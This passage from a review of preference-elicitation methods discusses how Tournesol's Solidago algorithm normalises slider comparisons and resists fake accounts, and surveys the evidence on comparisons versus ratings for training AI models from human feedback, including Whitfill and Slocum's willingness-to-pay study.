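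The slider also brings back some of the differences in how people use a scale. Of two contributors who had judged similar videos, one stayed near the middle and the other often went to the ends. The first algorithm also ignored any answer in the exact middle, even though contributors who leave the slider there mean that the videos are about equally good.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes a new algorithm that treats a middle answer as evidence of a small gap. With its published settings, a single answer of 9 out of 10 puts two videos about 20 times as far apart as a single answer of 1, so people's habits with the slider can have a large effect on their scores. To reduce this effect, the algorithm selects the 100 most active contributors among those it rates as trustworthy. It then adjusts everyone else's scores to the same scale, using videos that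 both they and the selected contributors have judged.

Anyone can join Tournesol, so it also needs protection against fake accounts and people who try to dominate the results. It gives more weight to contributors who have an email address from a trusted institution or whom other members have vouched for. In the first version, the score of a video with many contributors approached the median of their individual scores, so one person with extreme views could barely move it.

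Hoang and colleagues expected comparisons to produce more reliable judgements, but they based this on earlier research, not on a trial with their own contributors. The experiments on images and web pages described earlier showed no benefit from asking how much better one option was, compared with asking only which was better. Hoang and colleagues also acknowledge that comparisons seem to require more effort and may drive some users away, although the effort may also make people think harder. Some of the same researchers later developed SCoRa, the model that combines comparisons with ratings.

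### Training AI models

Developers use people's preferences to train AI models when they can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from a video game or a robot simulation. They picked the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't compare them. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and trained the AI to score well under it. About 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

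Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they reported no measurements of this. They did test both formats using answers that a computer calculated from each task's true score. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, and neither format was consistently better for the games. Because these answers contained no human error, the test compared how well the AI learned from each format, not how well people answer.

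Later developers often asked about more than two options at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose between four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the workers they had hired only 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would give 25% agreement. To collect comparisons faster, the developers had people rank four to nine answers at a time for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers still usually train on relative judgements and keep ratings as additional information. Many ask people to mark one answer as better or much better than the other.

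Recent studies have compared question formats with real people, though most measured time and agreement, not the quality of the resulting AI. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people agreed more when they compared image captions than when they rated them. Comparing saved no significant time, because each judgement took only about ten seconds and much of that was reading. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* found that judges agreed more about the two best systems when they saw the translations side by side. For other pairs of systems, the best format depended on the language.

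People can also score several options shown together. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) tested this with one to four translations on the screen. Judges needed less time per translation when they saw two rather than one, but showing more than two saved no further time. Their scores were most consistent when they saw three. When asked how many translations they could manage at most, no judge said more than four. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts rated a tool for comparing groups of behaviours as more efficient and useful than one for comparing pairs, but there were too few experts for a reliable result.

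Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that plain comparisons leave out information needed for training. Suppose one version of an AI model corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, and another version slightly improves the style of two other answers. The second version wins two comparisons out of three, although most people would rather have the first. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this. It would estimate similar gaps for a spelling mistake and a medical error, because nearly everyone prefers the answer without the mistake in both cases.

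To measure strength of preference, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements. People said that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing.

The researchers then tested whether the amounts helped to identify the version of a model that a person preferred overall. They used versions that differed on only three questions, so that people could judge each version as a whole. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred version in 90% of 401 cases, and training on plain choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In those, the amounts led to the preferred version 92% of the time and plain choices 33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either version counted as correct when a person liked both equally.)

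This is the best evidence in the section for asking how strongly people prefer one option to another. It seems to conflict with the experiments on images and web pages, but the tasks were different. Those experiments used the answers to decide which option was better, and a plain choice already shows that. Whitfill and Slocum had to weigh a gain on one question against a loss on another, so they needed to know the size of each difference. Their result doesn't favour scoring each answer by itself, since people always saw both answers before naming an amount.

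The amounts were hypothetical, and the researchers rescaled each person's figures to the same spread. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model, it favoured the answer people preferred only slightly more often with the amounts (51.6%) than with plain choices (51.1%). When they gave more weight to cases where people would have paid more, the figures were 56.7% with the amounts and 52.8% with plain choices.
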